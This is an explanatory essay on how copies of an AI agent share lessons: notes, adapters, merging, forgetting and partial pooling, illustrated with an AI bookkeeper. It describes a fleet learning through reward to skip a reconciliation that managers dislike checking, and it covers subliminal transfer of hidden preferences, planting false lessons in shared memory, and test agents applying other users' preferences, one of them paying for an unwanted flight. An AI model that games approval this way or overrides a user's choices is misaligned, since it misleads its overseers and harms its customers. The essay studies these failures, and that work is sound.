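Liu and colleagues found that the most useful remedy was to let the agent study the skills it had retrieved and rewrite them for its task. On a separate benchmark of command-line tasks, searching and rewriting together raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. Rewriting helped much less when the collection contained nothing relevant.

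For the bookkeeper, a skill's name and description matter almost as much as its contents. The copy at firm C has no record of the tax portal dropping a column, so it won't search for "missing tax codes". A description such as "use when opening any file from the tax portal" can prompt it to load the skill before anything goes wrong.

### Lessons that survive a change of model

Notes are easy to read, correct and delete, and unlike most adapters they remain usable when a new model replaces the old one. The swapped notes in the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues are good evidence of this. Their agent stored each lesson as a rule: WHEN a customer's situation has certain features, THEN take a certain action. It wrote the rule only after the session ended, so that it couldn't save a confident mistake halfway through. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 5's notes,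 compared with 17.0% while building up notes of its own. Sonnet had solved many more tasks, so it had more to pass on. On tasks that one model had never solved alone but the other had, notes from the other model brought success in roughly 31% of attempts in both directions. (Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.)

The same experiment gives little evidence that a lesson from one task helps with another. The agent attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the later tasks it had notes from most of the others. Yet on these first attempts, Mistral solved only 9 tasks when it received corrections and 6 when it kept no notes, a difference that could easily be chance. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule.

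### Context and weight updates side by side

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 9 billion weights a series of more closely related tasks, all from one environment, such as repairs to a single code repository or queries to a single database. They scored the model's 16 attempts at each new task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement came from earlier tasks.

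One version of the agent kept records of selected past attempts in its context. Another trained an adapter by reinforcement learning on all 16 attempts, and a third did both. The table shows the success rates under the policy that worked best on average, which was to keep only successful attempts and stop adding records once the space was full.

| Environment | No learning | Weight updates | Context | Both |
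|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Phone-style apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Putting experience in the model's context worked much better than updating its weights on the same kind of experience, as one would expect if models learn quickly from what they read and slowly from gradients. The advantage of using both was only 2.2 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs, but adding reinforcement learning raised the average under all four policies for choosing records, by as much as 6.3 points. Self-distillation was less reliable, and on its own it scored 27.1%, slightly worse than no learning.

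Weight updates did about as well as context in the database environment, which had 44 tasks, around twice as many as each of the others. This may mean weight updates catch up as experience accumulates, but four environments are too few to tell.

Agents that had the records spent less time rediscovering how an environment worked, but they also often skipped checks that the new task needed. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries. In one app task, an agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. With context alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted its work without checking. With reinforcement learning as well, it calculated the correct share, $29.75, and checked the requests before submitting. Mirtaheri and colleagues found more checking in all four environments when they added reinforcement learning to context,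 though they didn't establish that the checking caused the higher scores.

Something like catastrophic forgetting can also happen when lessons are stored as text. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested a method that keeps rewriting one set of instructions as the model moves through three unrelated subjects. Accuracy on finance questions rose by almost 40% while the method was working on finance, then fell nearly all the way back after it moved on to biology. Self-distillation into the weights kept more of its gains. A library with a separate file for each skill avoids this overwriting, but each copy has to find the right file. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) also tested three tasks in turn, and found that adapting the instructions and the weights together beat every version based on reinforcement learning alone.

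### What 320 kilobytes per token means

Records in context work well, but Patel's storage figures for Llama 3 70B show why a copy can't hold the records of the whole fleet. The model has 80 layers. For every token in the context, each layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes.

For the weights, Patel divides the model's total size by the amount of text it was trained on:

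(70 billion weights × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

Since 320 kilobytes is about 2.6 million bits, the ratio is roughly 35 million to one.

At 320 kilobytes per token, a context of about 430,000 tokens takes up as much memory as the whole model. Records of 10,000 sessions of 50,000 tokens each would take up about 160 terabytes. Newer designs store less per token, but many busy copies would still produce far more text than any one copy could hold.

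About 17 bits are enough to identify a token. The other 2.6 million bits are intermediate results that the model can recompute from the text and its weights. They make the text quick to use but add no information, so the ratio doesn't mean that a model learns 35 million times more from a token in context than from a token in training.

The figure of 0.075 bits is also an average. Training text is highly repetitive, and a model may store a famous sentence word for word while retaining almost nothing of an obscure one. If a developer trained the same model on twice as much text, the ratio would double to 70 million, even though the model would probably learn more.

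Written notes can compress lessons, as a model's weights can. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that people learn by compressing experience into intuitions and general knowledge, and that AI must therefore put its lessons back into the weights. But a copy that turns a 50,000-token session into a 100-token note has also compressed its experience, by a factor of 500. The note takes up a few hundred bytes on disk, and about 32 megabytes of memory while a copy has it in context. A company could easily provide that much for every lesson a copy needs, so the harder question is what the notes leave out.

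### The saxophone lesson

Patel's best-known argument against notes is an analogy from an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that a teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns to play this way, however many times the teacher improves the notes.

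Patel thinks written summaries work better in software engineering, where so much of the work is already text. But he says that even there, the coding agent Claude Code often undid improvements they had worked out together, because the automatic session summary left out the reasons for them.

The analogy is persuasive for skills that the reader lacks altogether, but a new copy of a model can already do everything the previous copy could do at the start of its session. If the next student were already a professional saxophonist, a note that one key sticks would help immediately. Most of SkillClaw's successful skills were of this kind, and so is the note about the tax portal.

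Copies can also read examples as well as instructions. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents improved when given records of whole successful attempts, though nobody had explained why those attempts succeeded. Examples can therefore convey some skill that nobody has put into words, as long as the model can infer it from them.

The analogy is stronger for skills that take many examples to learn, such as an auditor's ability to spot doctored invoices. The company could give each copy worked cases instead of a note. At 1,000 tokens a case, 50 cases would use 50,000 tokens of context in every session, whereas training could draw on tens of thousands of cases and leave the context free.

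Training also has difficulties. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that reinforcement learning could work much like learning on the job, where people notice what went well or badly and adjust. He thinks current models are limited because they judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example. Both weaknesses would matter for detecting doctored invoices, since a copy that misses a forgery usually gets no sign of its mistake.

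## When lessons from different places conflict or are wrong

Pooling can go wrong in four ways that are easy to confuse. Two firms may need different lessons, each right at one firm and wrong at the other. Two tasks may push the same weights in opposite directions during training, even though some other set of weights would do both well. New training may erase what the model already knew. Or a lesson may be false, and then more effective pooling does more harm. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, a better way to merge weights can't settle how a firm should treat freight. Telling the model which firm it is working for may help with that, but it won't stop the model from learning a bad habit such as skipping a reconciliation.

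### Lessons that are each right in one place

Suppose the two customers' errors in the single-weight model now rise equally steeply. Customer 1's error is (w − 1)² and customer 2's is (w + 1)². The sum is 2w² + 2, which is lowest at w = 0, where each customer has an error of 1. Separate models could give both customers an error of zero. Training centrally or averaging more often doesn't help, because w = 0 already minimizes the sum.

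If one customer supplies more sessions, the compromise moves towards that customer. When a share p of the sessions comes from customer 1, training minimises p(w − 1)² + (1 − p)(w + 1)² and settles at w = 2p − 1. With p = 0.9, the weight is 0.8, customer 1's error is 0.04 and customer 2's is 3.24.

The conflict arose because the model couldn't see which customer it was serving. Suppose it now receives a signal s, which is +1 in customer 1's sessions and −1 in customer 2's, and has a second weight v, so its output is w + vs. The errors become (w + v − 1)² and (w − v + 1)², and setting w = 0 and v = 1 makes both zero. More generally, the lowest average squared error any model can reach is the variance left in the right answer given everything the model can see. Here that variance is 1 without the signal, because the right answer is +1 or −1 equally often, and zero with it.

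For the bookkeeper, the signal could be the firm's name, but a note in the context about how the firm treats freight would be better. If such notes are in the context during training, the sessions from firms A and B no longer conflict, because the model learns from both to follow the firm's policy. It can then do the same at a firm it has never worked for.

If a company strips identifying details from sessions before training on them, the conflict can return. Two sessions may then show the same invoice with opposite entries, and the model will tend to learn the more common treatment. The company can often avoid this by deleting the firm's name but keeping its accounting policy, unless the policy is itself the secret, as with firm C's discount.

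Sometimes nobody has recorded the information a copy needs, and the copy should ask for it. Suppose 70% of firms record freight as an expense, a wrong entry takes an hour to fix, and a question takes the manager two minutes. Guessing "expense" wastes 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so asking is much faster. Guessing saves time only when the copy is more than about 97% sure. A copy can also see information that it should ignore, such as another user's preference in a shared memory.

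### Updates that pull in opposite directions

Two tasks can interfere in training even when one set of weights could do both. The usual test compares their gradients, g₁ and g₂, by cosine similarity:

cos = g₁·g₂ / (|g₁||g₂|).

The value is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When it is negative, a small step that reduces one task's error increases the other's. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a repair called gradient projection. Whenever the similarity is negative, the training program removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

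g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂,

and likewise for g₂. It then adds the two results.

Suppose a model has two weights, and two tasks have gradients g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 0). The cosine similarity of the gradients is about −0.95, so they conflict. Removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other changes them to (0, 1) and (−0.1, 0.3). The table shows how fast each task's error falls at the start of the step.

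| Update | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (2, 1) | 7 | −2 |
| Projected sum, (−0.1, 1.3) | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Neither task gets worse after projection, but task 1 improves much more slowly. Projection can't help with the two customers who need opposite answers, because their gradients at w = 0 are exactly opposite and removing the conflicting parts leaves nothing.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, tested projection in reinforcement learning. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on a mixture of mathematics and open-ended chat, and later added instruction following for a three-task test. They compared plain mixing, projection over the whole model, and their own method, which projects separately within each module, or component, of the network. They argue that a conflict in one module shouldn't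 hold back learning in the others.

| Average score | Plain mixing | Whole-model projection | Module-by-module projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, two tasks | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, two tasks | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama, three tasks | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

The gains are uneven. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement with the module-by-module method came from one of the eleven tests, a chat benchmark on which its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Methods of this kind also face an older objection. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts that large studies found ordinary training did just as well once researchers had tuned how much each task counted. Cai and colleagues did try different mixtures of mathematics and chat, and even with 90% mathematics, the mixed model was worse at mathematics than a model trained on mathematics alone.

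Other combinations of tasks hardly conflict. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports little interference when a model with 4 billion weights learned mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use together by reinforcement learning, and the reasoning tasks helped one another. A program could check the answers in all five areas. Chat responses can't be checked that way, and Cai and colleagues found that chat training made their model's outputs more varied while mathematics training made them less so. An AI bookkeeper that has to post exact entries and write tactful letters to clients may face a similar conflict.

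**Sign conflicts in merging.** The same kind of conflict can appear after training, when a developer merges specialists and one has raised a weight that another lowered. *TIES-Merging* (2023) proposed a three-step repair. The developer first discards each specialist's smaller changes, often keeping only the largest 20%. For each weight, the developer then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total.

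Suppose specialists A, B and C changed one weight by +0.08, −0.03 and +0.02. The plain average is about +0.023. If the first step discards C's change, the other two sum to +0.05. The sum is positive because A's change is larger, so TIES keeps A's +0.08 in full and drops B's −0.03, even if B's change matters more to the customers.

In some recent tests TIES did far better than plain averaging, but task arithmetic, which ignores signs, did nearly as well. *Enough is as good as a feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) merged specialists in pairs and measured how much of their performance was lost.

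| Test | Plain averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge*, five specialists: average score | 53.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Ren and colleagues, trained by reward: loss | 17% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Ren and colleagues, trained on examples: loss | 22% | 18% | 19% |

Most of the advantage over averaging therefore seems to come from not shrinking each specialist's changes, and only a little from settling disagreements about sign. This fits a direct count in *Altair-Nidhogg*, which found opposite signs in only about 12% of the weights that both specialists in a pair had changed a lot. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) merged four driving planners, each trained for its own operating area, whose changes were nearly at right angles to each other. In a new region, TIES and plain averaging both had errors of about 22 metres, against 18 for the best single planner and 5 for a planner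 trained on all the data.

TIES also does poorly with models that were not selected to work together. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged random groups of up to 12 public versions of each of four models. Task arithmetic reliably improved results, generally by less than 1%, while TIES stayed close to the starting model. This is partly because they multiplied the merged change by 0.1 for TIES and by 1 for task arithmetic. *Souper-Model* (2025) reports that TIES severely damaged tool use, and that plain averaging of carefully selected models was steadier.

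### New learning that erases old

Training reduces error on the examples it uses but doesn't protect abilities that those examples don't test. The result is catastrophic forgetting, which can happen even when the model can see which customer it is serving. If the signal s is fainter, +0.5 for customer 1 and −0.5 for customer 2, the weights w = 0 and v = 2 would serve both perfectly. Training on customer 1 alone, starting from zero, ends at w = 0.8 and v = 0.4. Training on customer 2 alone then ends at w = −0.48 and v = 1.04, and customer 1's error rises from zero to 0.92. Training on both together would have reached those perfect weights. With the full signal of +1 and −1, training on one after the other does no damage, because the two customers' updates are at right angles.

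In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, to a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They then tested it on general-knowledge questions it had been able to answer before. Its score fell by 89% when training could change every weight and by 71% when training changed only an adapter. An adapter leaves the original weights intact, but the model still forgets while the adapter is switched on.

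Their remedy, sparse memory finetuning, cut the loss to 11% while teaching the facts at least as well. It needs a model in which one layer is a memory with a million slots, and each token uses only a few of them. For each new fact, the training program counts how often the model uses each slot and compares this with the slot's use on ordinary text. It then updates the 500 slots most specific to the new fact and freezes everything else. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such memories to existing models and also found very little forgetting, whereas training all the weights badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

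It is less clear how this would work for a fleet. At 500 slots per lesson, 100,000 lessons would rewrite each of the million slots 50 times on average, so later lessons might overwrite earlier ones. Also, the lessons in the experiments were facts, which are easier to confine to a few slots than a skill such as judging whether an invoice looks genuine.

**Why reinforcement learning forgets less.** In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model imitates worked examples. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had left old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised training had damaged them.

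Their explanation is that most tasks have many acceptable answers, and reinforcement learning moves the model to the ones nearest its existing behaviour. Suppose a model gives acceptable answer A a probability of 40%, acceptable answer B 10%, and wrong answers 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards the good answers among the model's own attempts, so it tends towards 80% for A and 20% for B, keeping their proportions. Supervised training on worked examples that all use B tends towards 100% for B. The KL divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), is one measure of how far the new probabilities q have moved from the old ones p. It is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 after reinforcement learning and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 after supervised training.

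This distance, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting on old ones. In a small network that classified images, it accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting. A version with p and q exchanged accounted for 96% in that network and 71% in the language models. When the researchers gave the small network worked examples chosen to keep it as close as possible to its starting point, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage didn't come from reward itself. They don't know why moving further on a new task damages old ones, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models. Still, the finding favours training a fleet on sessions from its current weights over training it to imitate procedures that experts wrote in their own way.

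Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, taught a model with 1.5 billion weights four subjects in turn. Supervised training left it 23.1% below its starting level on average, and reinforcement learning left it 24.9% above. Most of the supervised loss came from logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 31% to 9%, while the other three subjects fell much less. Zhu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning's success partly to its changing few weights. *RL's Razor* gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiments, the untouched weights resulted from rounding in a 16-bit number format, and training in a more precise format changed weights throughout the network but gave the same performance.

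Models trained with reinforcement learning can still forget a lot. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama on mathematics and then chat, it averaged 31.0 on the chat tests. When they trained it in the opposite order, it averaged −0.1 (one of the tests allows negative scores). In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a model on coding, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 57.7 at the end.

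Gradient similarity gave no warning of this. Measured over the whole model, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost at right angles. If later training moves the weights by δ, the change in the old task's error is approximately

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the old task's error and H describes how that error curves. Once the model has learned the old task well, g is close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes whatever the direction of δ. The second term can still be large. Customer 1's gradient is zero at w = 1, yet moving the weight to −1 raises that customer's error to 4.

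Ding and colleagues also found that a short return to mathematics training brought the score back to 66.0, with little effect on the other subjects. Much of the skill was evidently still there. This supports replay, a simple precaution that mixes some old examples into new training. The bookkeeper closes most firms' annual accounts in January, so a model that learns only from the latest sessions could become worse at it by the following December. Training on a sample of January's sessions throughout the year would be an inexpensive safeguard, provided customers allow the company to keep them.

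### Bad lessons that reach every copy

None of these methods helps if the lesson is wrong. At firm B, the manager approves the accounts sooner when the copy skips the reconciliation. Suppose managers everywhere approve 95% of accounts when the copy skips it and 90% when it doesn't. After 20 sessions of each kind, the 5-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so a copy learning alone could easily miss it. With 10,000 pooled sessions of each kind, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and the fleet will almost certainly learn the shortcut.

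Pooling may teach all copies of a model a bad habit that no single copy had enough evidence to learn, much as Composer learned from many users' sessions to avoid risky edits. The habit then reaches every firm that uses the model, including those whose managers would have objected. Anyone who can write to a shared memory could also plant a false lesson there.

**Subliminal learning.** Reading the training material and deleting anything suspicious doesn't always keep bad lessons out, as Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats their experiment. A model told to love cats continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format. A second copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for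 its favourite animal, this copy may then say "cat" much more often than before.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down ten generations of models. They first trained a model to name owls in every answer about animals. Each later model was a copy of the original model, from before the owl training, trained only on lists of numbers its predecessor produced. The first generation trained on numbers mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did. These rates are probably higher than usual, because the researchers picked two of their three chains of models based on how many usable number lists the owl-trained model produced.

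The effect depends heavily on the models sharing a common origin. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that instructing a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in roughly one direction. The shift slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way specific to that model. A copy that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires the same shift, and with it the preference. The same numbers don't correspond to the same shift in a different model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training can also pass on related preferences, such as one for a similar colour.

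A model's hidden preference can even pass to another model through grades. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a small model wrote made-up words or numbers, and a second model with a favourite animal scored them. The first model never saw the second's writing, yet its preferences moved towards that animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by a few per cent. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the two models came from different families.

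All copies in a fleet have a common origin, so a company can't dismiss the risk. Suppose firm B instructs its bookkeeper to favour one supplier, and the company trains a shared adapter on that copy's work after deleting every mention of the supplier. Some of the preference might survive. But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and mostly disappeared when the model was used with different instructions from those in training. In one case, they trained a model on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under the same standard instructions and in 13% without them. The rate before training was 9%. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with adapters. For most companies, openly rewarded mistakes like the skipped reconciliation are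 a bigger danger.

### When pooling exposes a mistake instead

Pooled evidence can also reveal errors that no single customer could detect. Suppose skipping the reconciliation raises the chance of a serious mistake in a month's accounts from 0.5% to 2%. A firm that closes its books monthly would expect a serious mistake about once in four years with the shortcut and once in 17 without it, too rarely for its manager to tell the difference. But 10,000 such firms close 120,000 sets of accounts a year. If copies skip the step in half of them, there will be about 1,200 serious mistakes with the shortcut and 300 without it. Auditors who check only one set in a hundred should find about 12 and 3 of these, a large enough difference to justify a closer look.

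This works only if someone records the mistakes and connects them to the sessions that caused them. Adding the audit findings to the reward may not be enough. Skipping the reconciliation raises the chance of approval by 5 percentage points, but raises the chance that an auditor finds a mistake by only 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015 points. One audited mistake would have to count more than 300 times as much as one approval to cancel that advantage. The company would do better to use the pooled records to find the cause, then treat any session without a reconciliation as a failure.

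Whether pooling corrects more errors than it spreads depends mainly on where the feedback comes from and how soon it arrives. It should correct more when copies make different mistakes and the outcomes are quick and hard to fake. For example, if copies used a faulty method to rebuild the tax portal's missing column, the tax authority would soon reject returns from many firms at once. If the copies all make the same mistake and the people judging them like the result, pooling will spread the mistake before correcting it. An audit nine months later may still catch the skipped reconciliations, but with an update every five hours, the company could have released more than 1,300 new versions of the model by then.

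## One model for all, one per customer, or a shared core with private parts

Even when every lesson is true, a company has to decide how much one customer's experience should shape the copies that work for another. It could train one model on everyone's sessions, train a separate model for each customer, or combine a shared core with private parts for each customer. The choice is largely a statistical trade-off, because a customer's own sessions are all about that customer but are few, while most of the fleet's many sessions are about other customers.

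### Ten relevant observations or millions of less relevant ones

Suppose the AI bookkeeper forecasts each firm's cash and needs to know how many weeks the firm's clients take, on average, to pay an invoice. Payment times within a firm have a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of two weeks). Firm A has ten paid invoices so far. If Firm A's copy uses the average of those ten, its expected squared error is 4/10 = 0.4.

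The company has seen millions of invoices, so it knows the average across all firms almost exactly. But firms' true averages vary around this fleet average with a variance of 0.1, so a copy that uses the fleet average for firm A has an expected squared error of 0.1, a quarter of the error from using firm A's own data. Signing up more customers wouldn't reduce this error, because it comes from real differences between firms.

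The copy can do better still by mixing the two averages. If it gives its own average a weight of w, the expected squared error is 0.4w² + 0.1(1 − w)². This is lowest at w = 0.2, where it equals 0.08. More generally, if σ² is the variance within a firm, τ² the variance between firms and n the number of the firm's own observations, the best weight is

w = n/(n + σ²/τ²),

which here is n/(n + 40).

| Firm's own invoices | Error using own average | Error using fleet average | Error using best mix | Weight on own average |
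|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 91% |

Firm A's own data become as good as the fleet average at 40 invoices. Statisticians call a mix of the two partial pooling. *Multilevel Linear Models*, a textbook chapter by Gelman and Hill, presents it as a compromise between complete pooling, which ignores the differences between groups, and no pooling, which fits a separate model to each group. Insurers have long set premiums this way, giving a client's own claims more weight as the client's record grows.

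On average, the mix is never worse than the better of the two simple options, but it can't cut that option's error by more than half. With ten invoices, the typical error is 4.4 days using firm A's average, 2.2 days using the fleet's and 2.0 days using the mix. So for a single quantity like this one, choosing the better simple option gives most of the benefit.

In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021), Chen, Zheng and colleagues proved a similar result for a wide class of models. They compared federated averaging, which gives all customers one model, with training a separate model for each customer. If customers differ by less than a certain threshold, no method can improve on the worst-case error of federated averaging by more than a constant factor. Above the threshold, the same is true of separate training. As in the invoice example, the threshold shrinks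 in proportion to 1/n, where n is the amount of data each customer has. Chen and colleagues suggest that a company could train both ways, test the results and keep whichever does better.

The proof assumes that each model's error has a single, well-behaved minimum, which isn't true of large neural networks. It also assumes that customers have roughly equal amounts of data. But in a real fleet, a wholesaler might collect 40 paid invoices in a day, while a new café might need several months to collect as many. One product may therefore need different arrangements for different customers.

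The right weight also depends on the lesson. The fault in the tax portal is the same for every firm, so τ² is zero and firm A's own experience of it should get no extra weight. Firms differ completely in how they treat freight, and one clear statement from the manager is enough to establish a firm's practice, so a firm's own evidence should outweigh the pooled evidence after a single observation.

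A copy can use probabilities to combine the fleet's experience with the firm's, even though nobody should average two freight rules. If 70% of firms record freight as an expense, the odds that a new firm adds it to stock start at 30 to 70. Suppose the copy finds an old entry that is nine times as likely at a firm that adds freight to stock. The odds become 270 to 70, a probability of about 79%. The copy should still ask the manager, but it now has a good idea of what the answer will be.

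### ShareMem: shared procedures, private preferences

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* introduced ShareMem in September 2026, a system that applies the shared-core arrangement to text. Each user's agent keeps notes called experiences, which describe how to do a kind of task and which personal requirements to check, and notes called preferences, which record what those requirements are for that user. The system shares only the experiences. For the bookkeeper, a shared experience might be "look up how the firm treats freight before posting its first invoice", while firm A's treatment of freight would stay in firm A's notes.

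After a session, a model revises the user's own experiences and replaces specific names and values with blanks. Only the revisions it accepts go to the next step, where a model decides whether to add them to the shared pool, merge them with existing entries or leave the pool unchanged. When an agent starts a task, it receives up to five experiences in total from the user's own notes and the shared pool. It also receives up to ten of the user's preferences if the task involves any, and can search for more while it works.

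The researchers tested ShareMem with four models on three benchmarks. Mind2Web asks an agent to choose the next action on recorded web pages. VitaBench 2.0 covers deliveries, shops and travel for 56 simulated users with changing preferences. MemoryCode asks an agent to write code that follows rules a user gave in earlier sessions, such as how to name functions. The table shows how many more points the same agent scored with ShareMem than with only its own user's notes.

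| Model | Web pages | Services | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 4.10 | 2.16 | 2.91 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 3.79 | 2.46 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 2.46 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.35 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

Sharing helped in all twelve cases, but the private notes helped far more on the two benchmarks that involve preferences. Giving Qwen its own user's preferences raised its success on services from 7.0% to 26.9% and its coding score from 2.6 to 59.8. A large effect is to be expected, since those benchmarks test whether an agent respects personal requirements. A benchmark made up mostly of faults like the one in the tax portal would probably favour sharing.

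**Sharing helped users who lacked experience of their own.** In the web test, the researchers kept the same tasks and human demonstrations and changed only which of 20 simulated users owned them. When users had no experience of the websites in their tasks, sharing raised Qwen's success rate by 4.10 points. When they had experience of the right website for about half their tasks, the gain was 1.30 points. When they had it for 99% of their tasks, sharing made almost no difference (−0.13 points). This fits the reasoning behind partial pooling, since the fleet's experience is worth less to a customer who already has plenty. A company therefore can't judge the value of pooling from its established customers alone, because the benefit goes mainly to new customers and to existing customers doing something new.

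**The gain from sharing also depended on the quality of the demonstrations.** In the main web test, they came from people who had completed the tasks correctly. Replacing them with an agent's own recorded attempts, including its mistakes, lowered ShareMem's success rate from 46.6% to 40.7%. The success rate of the agent with only its own user's notes fell from 41.9% to 40.4%, so the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. The unshared notes came from other websites and had less influence on the task, which may be why their quality mattered less.

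This is a serious limitation because a deployed fleet learns mostly from its own attempts. Filtering out poor attempts helps only a little. In another version of the web test, agents began with no experience and saved only attempts that were at least partly successful. The best results came from saving attempts in which at least 90% of the steps were right. Qwen then succeeded on 39.0% of steps, compared with about 37% without memory. Requiring attempts to be nearly perfect gave 37.8%, because only 34 attempts qualified, from just 15 websites.

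**Labels didn't always stop agents from using other people's preferences.** The researchers also tried sharing everything. They labelled each preference with its user and told agents not to apply other users' choices, but agents sometimes did. One ordered a hot milk tea for a user who wanted extra ice, and attributed the choice to that user's past orders. Another booked and paid for a business-class flight because a different user preferred business class.

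To count such errors, the researchers had a model review failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences, and accepted a case only if the model reached the same verdict three times. They confirmed 235 cases among 6,809 failures on services and 166 among 4,904 on coding, or about 3.4% of each. With Gemma on coding, the rate was 10.7%. These counts don't include errors the reviewing model missed. Sharing preferences also lowered the average score below ShareMem's for every model on both benchmarks. Labeling firm A's freight rule "firm A only" in a common memory is therefore a weak safeguard. Preventing firm B's copies from retrieving the rule would be safer.

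### How much of a private adapter is personal?

A company that wants private weights for each customer can train a separate adapter for each one. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much of such an adapter is specific to its user. Wherever an adapter acts, it changes a list of 4,096 numbers inside the network, and this change can be described as a direction in a space with that many dimensions. Sui and colleagues found the 32 most important directions in one group of users' adapters, then measured how much of the change in other users' adapters lay along them.

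They measured this as a share of energy, the sum of the squared sizes of the changes. If a change is 3 units in one direction and 4 in another at right angles to it, its energy is 9 + 16 = 25, and the first direction accounts for 36%. Across four tasks, the 32 directions accounted for 54% to 68% of the energy in adapters for users who had played no part in choosing those directions, compared with less than 1% for random directions.

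Most of this overlap seems to come from training the adapters on the same kind of task, rather than from people having similar tastes. Sui and colleagues also shuffled the training examples among imaginary users and trained an adapter for each. The 32 main directions from these adapters still captured 38% to 54% of the energy in the real users' adapters. Keeping each real user's examples together added only 14 to 21 percentage points.

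Customers can also share a direction without sharing a lesson. In the single-weight example, customer 1 needs w = 1 and customer 2 needs the opposite, w = −1. Both changes lie along the same line, so one direction captures all their energy. A company can share that direction across customers, but each customer still needs a private number that sets how far to move along it and which way.

Sui and colleagues built a system called LINEUP on this principle. It trains a bank of small adapter components on many users' data. For a new user, it selects components based on the person's history and combines them according to each new request. It then makes a further correction controlled by eight numbers, the only ones it trains for that user. The table compares LINEUP with private adapters of 4.19 million numbers, both using Llama-2-7B as the base model. The writing scores measure how many words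 the output shares with what the user actually wrote.

| Task | No personalization | Private adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tags, accuracy | 47.0% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories, accuracy | 78.3% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings, average error | 0.221 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| News headlines, word overlap | 18.6 | 21.6 | 22.2 |
| Titles of research papers, word overlap | 47.7 | 53.5 | 56.4 |
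| Rewritten tweets, word overlap | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.4 |

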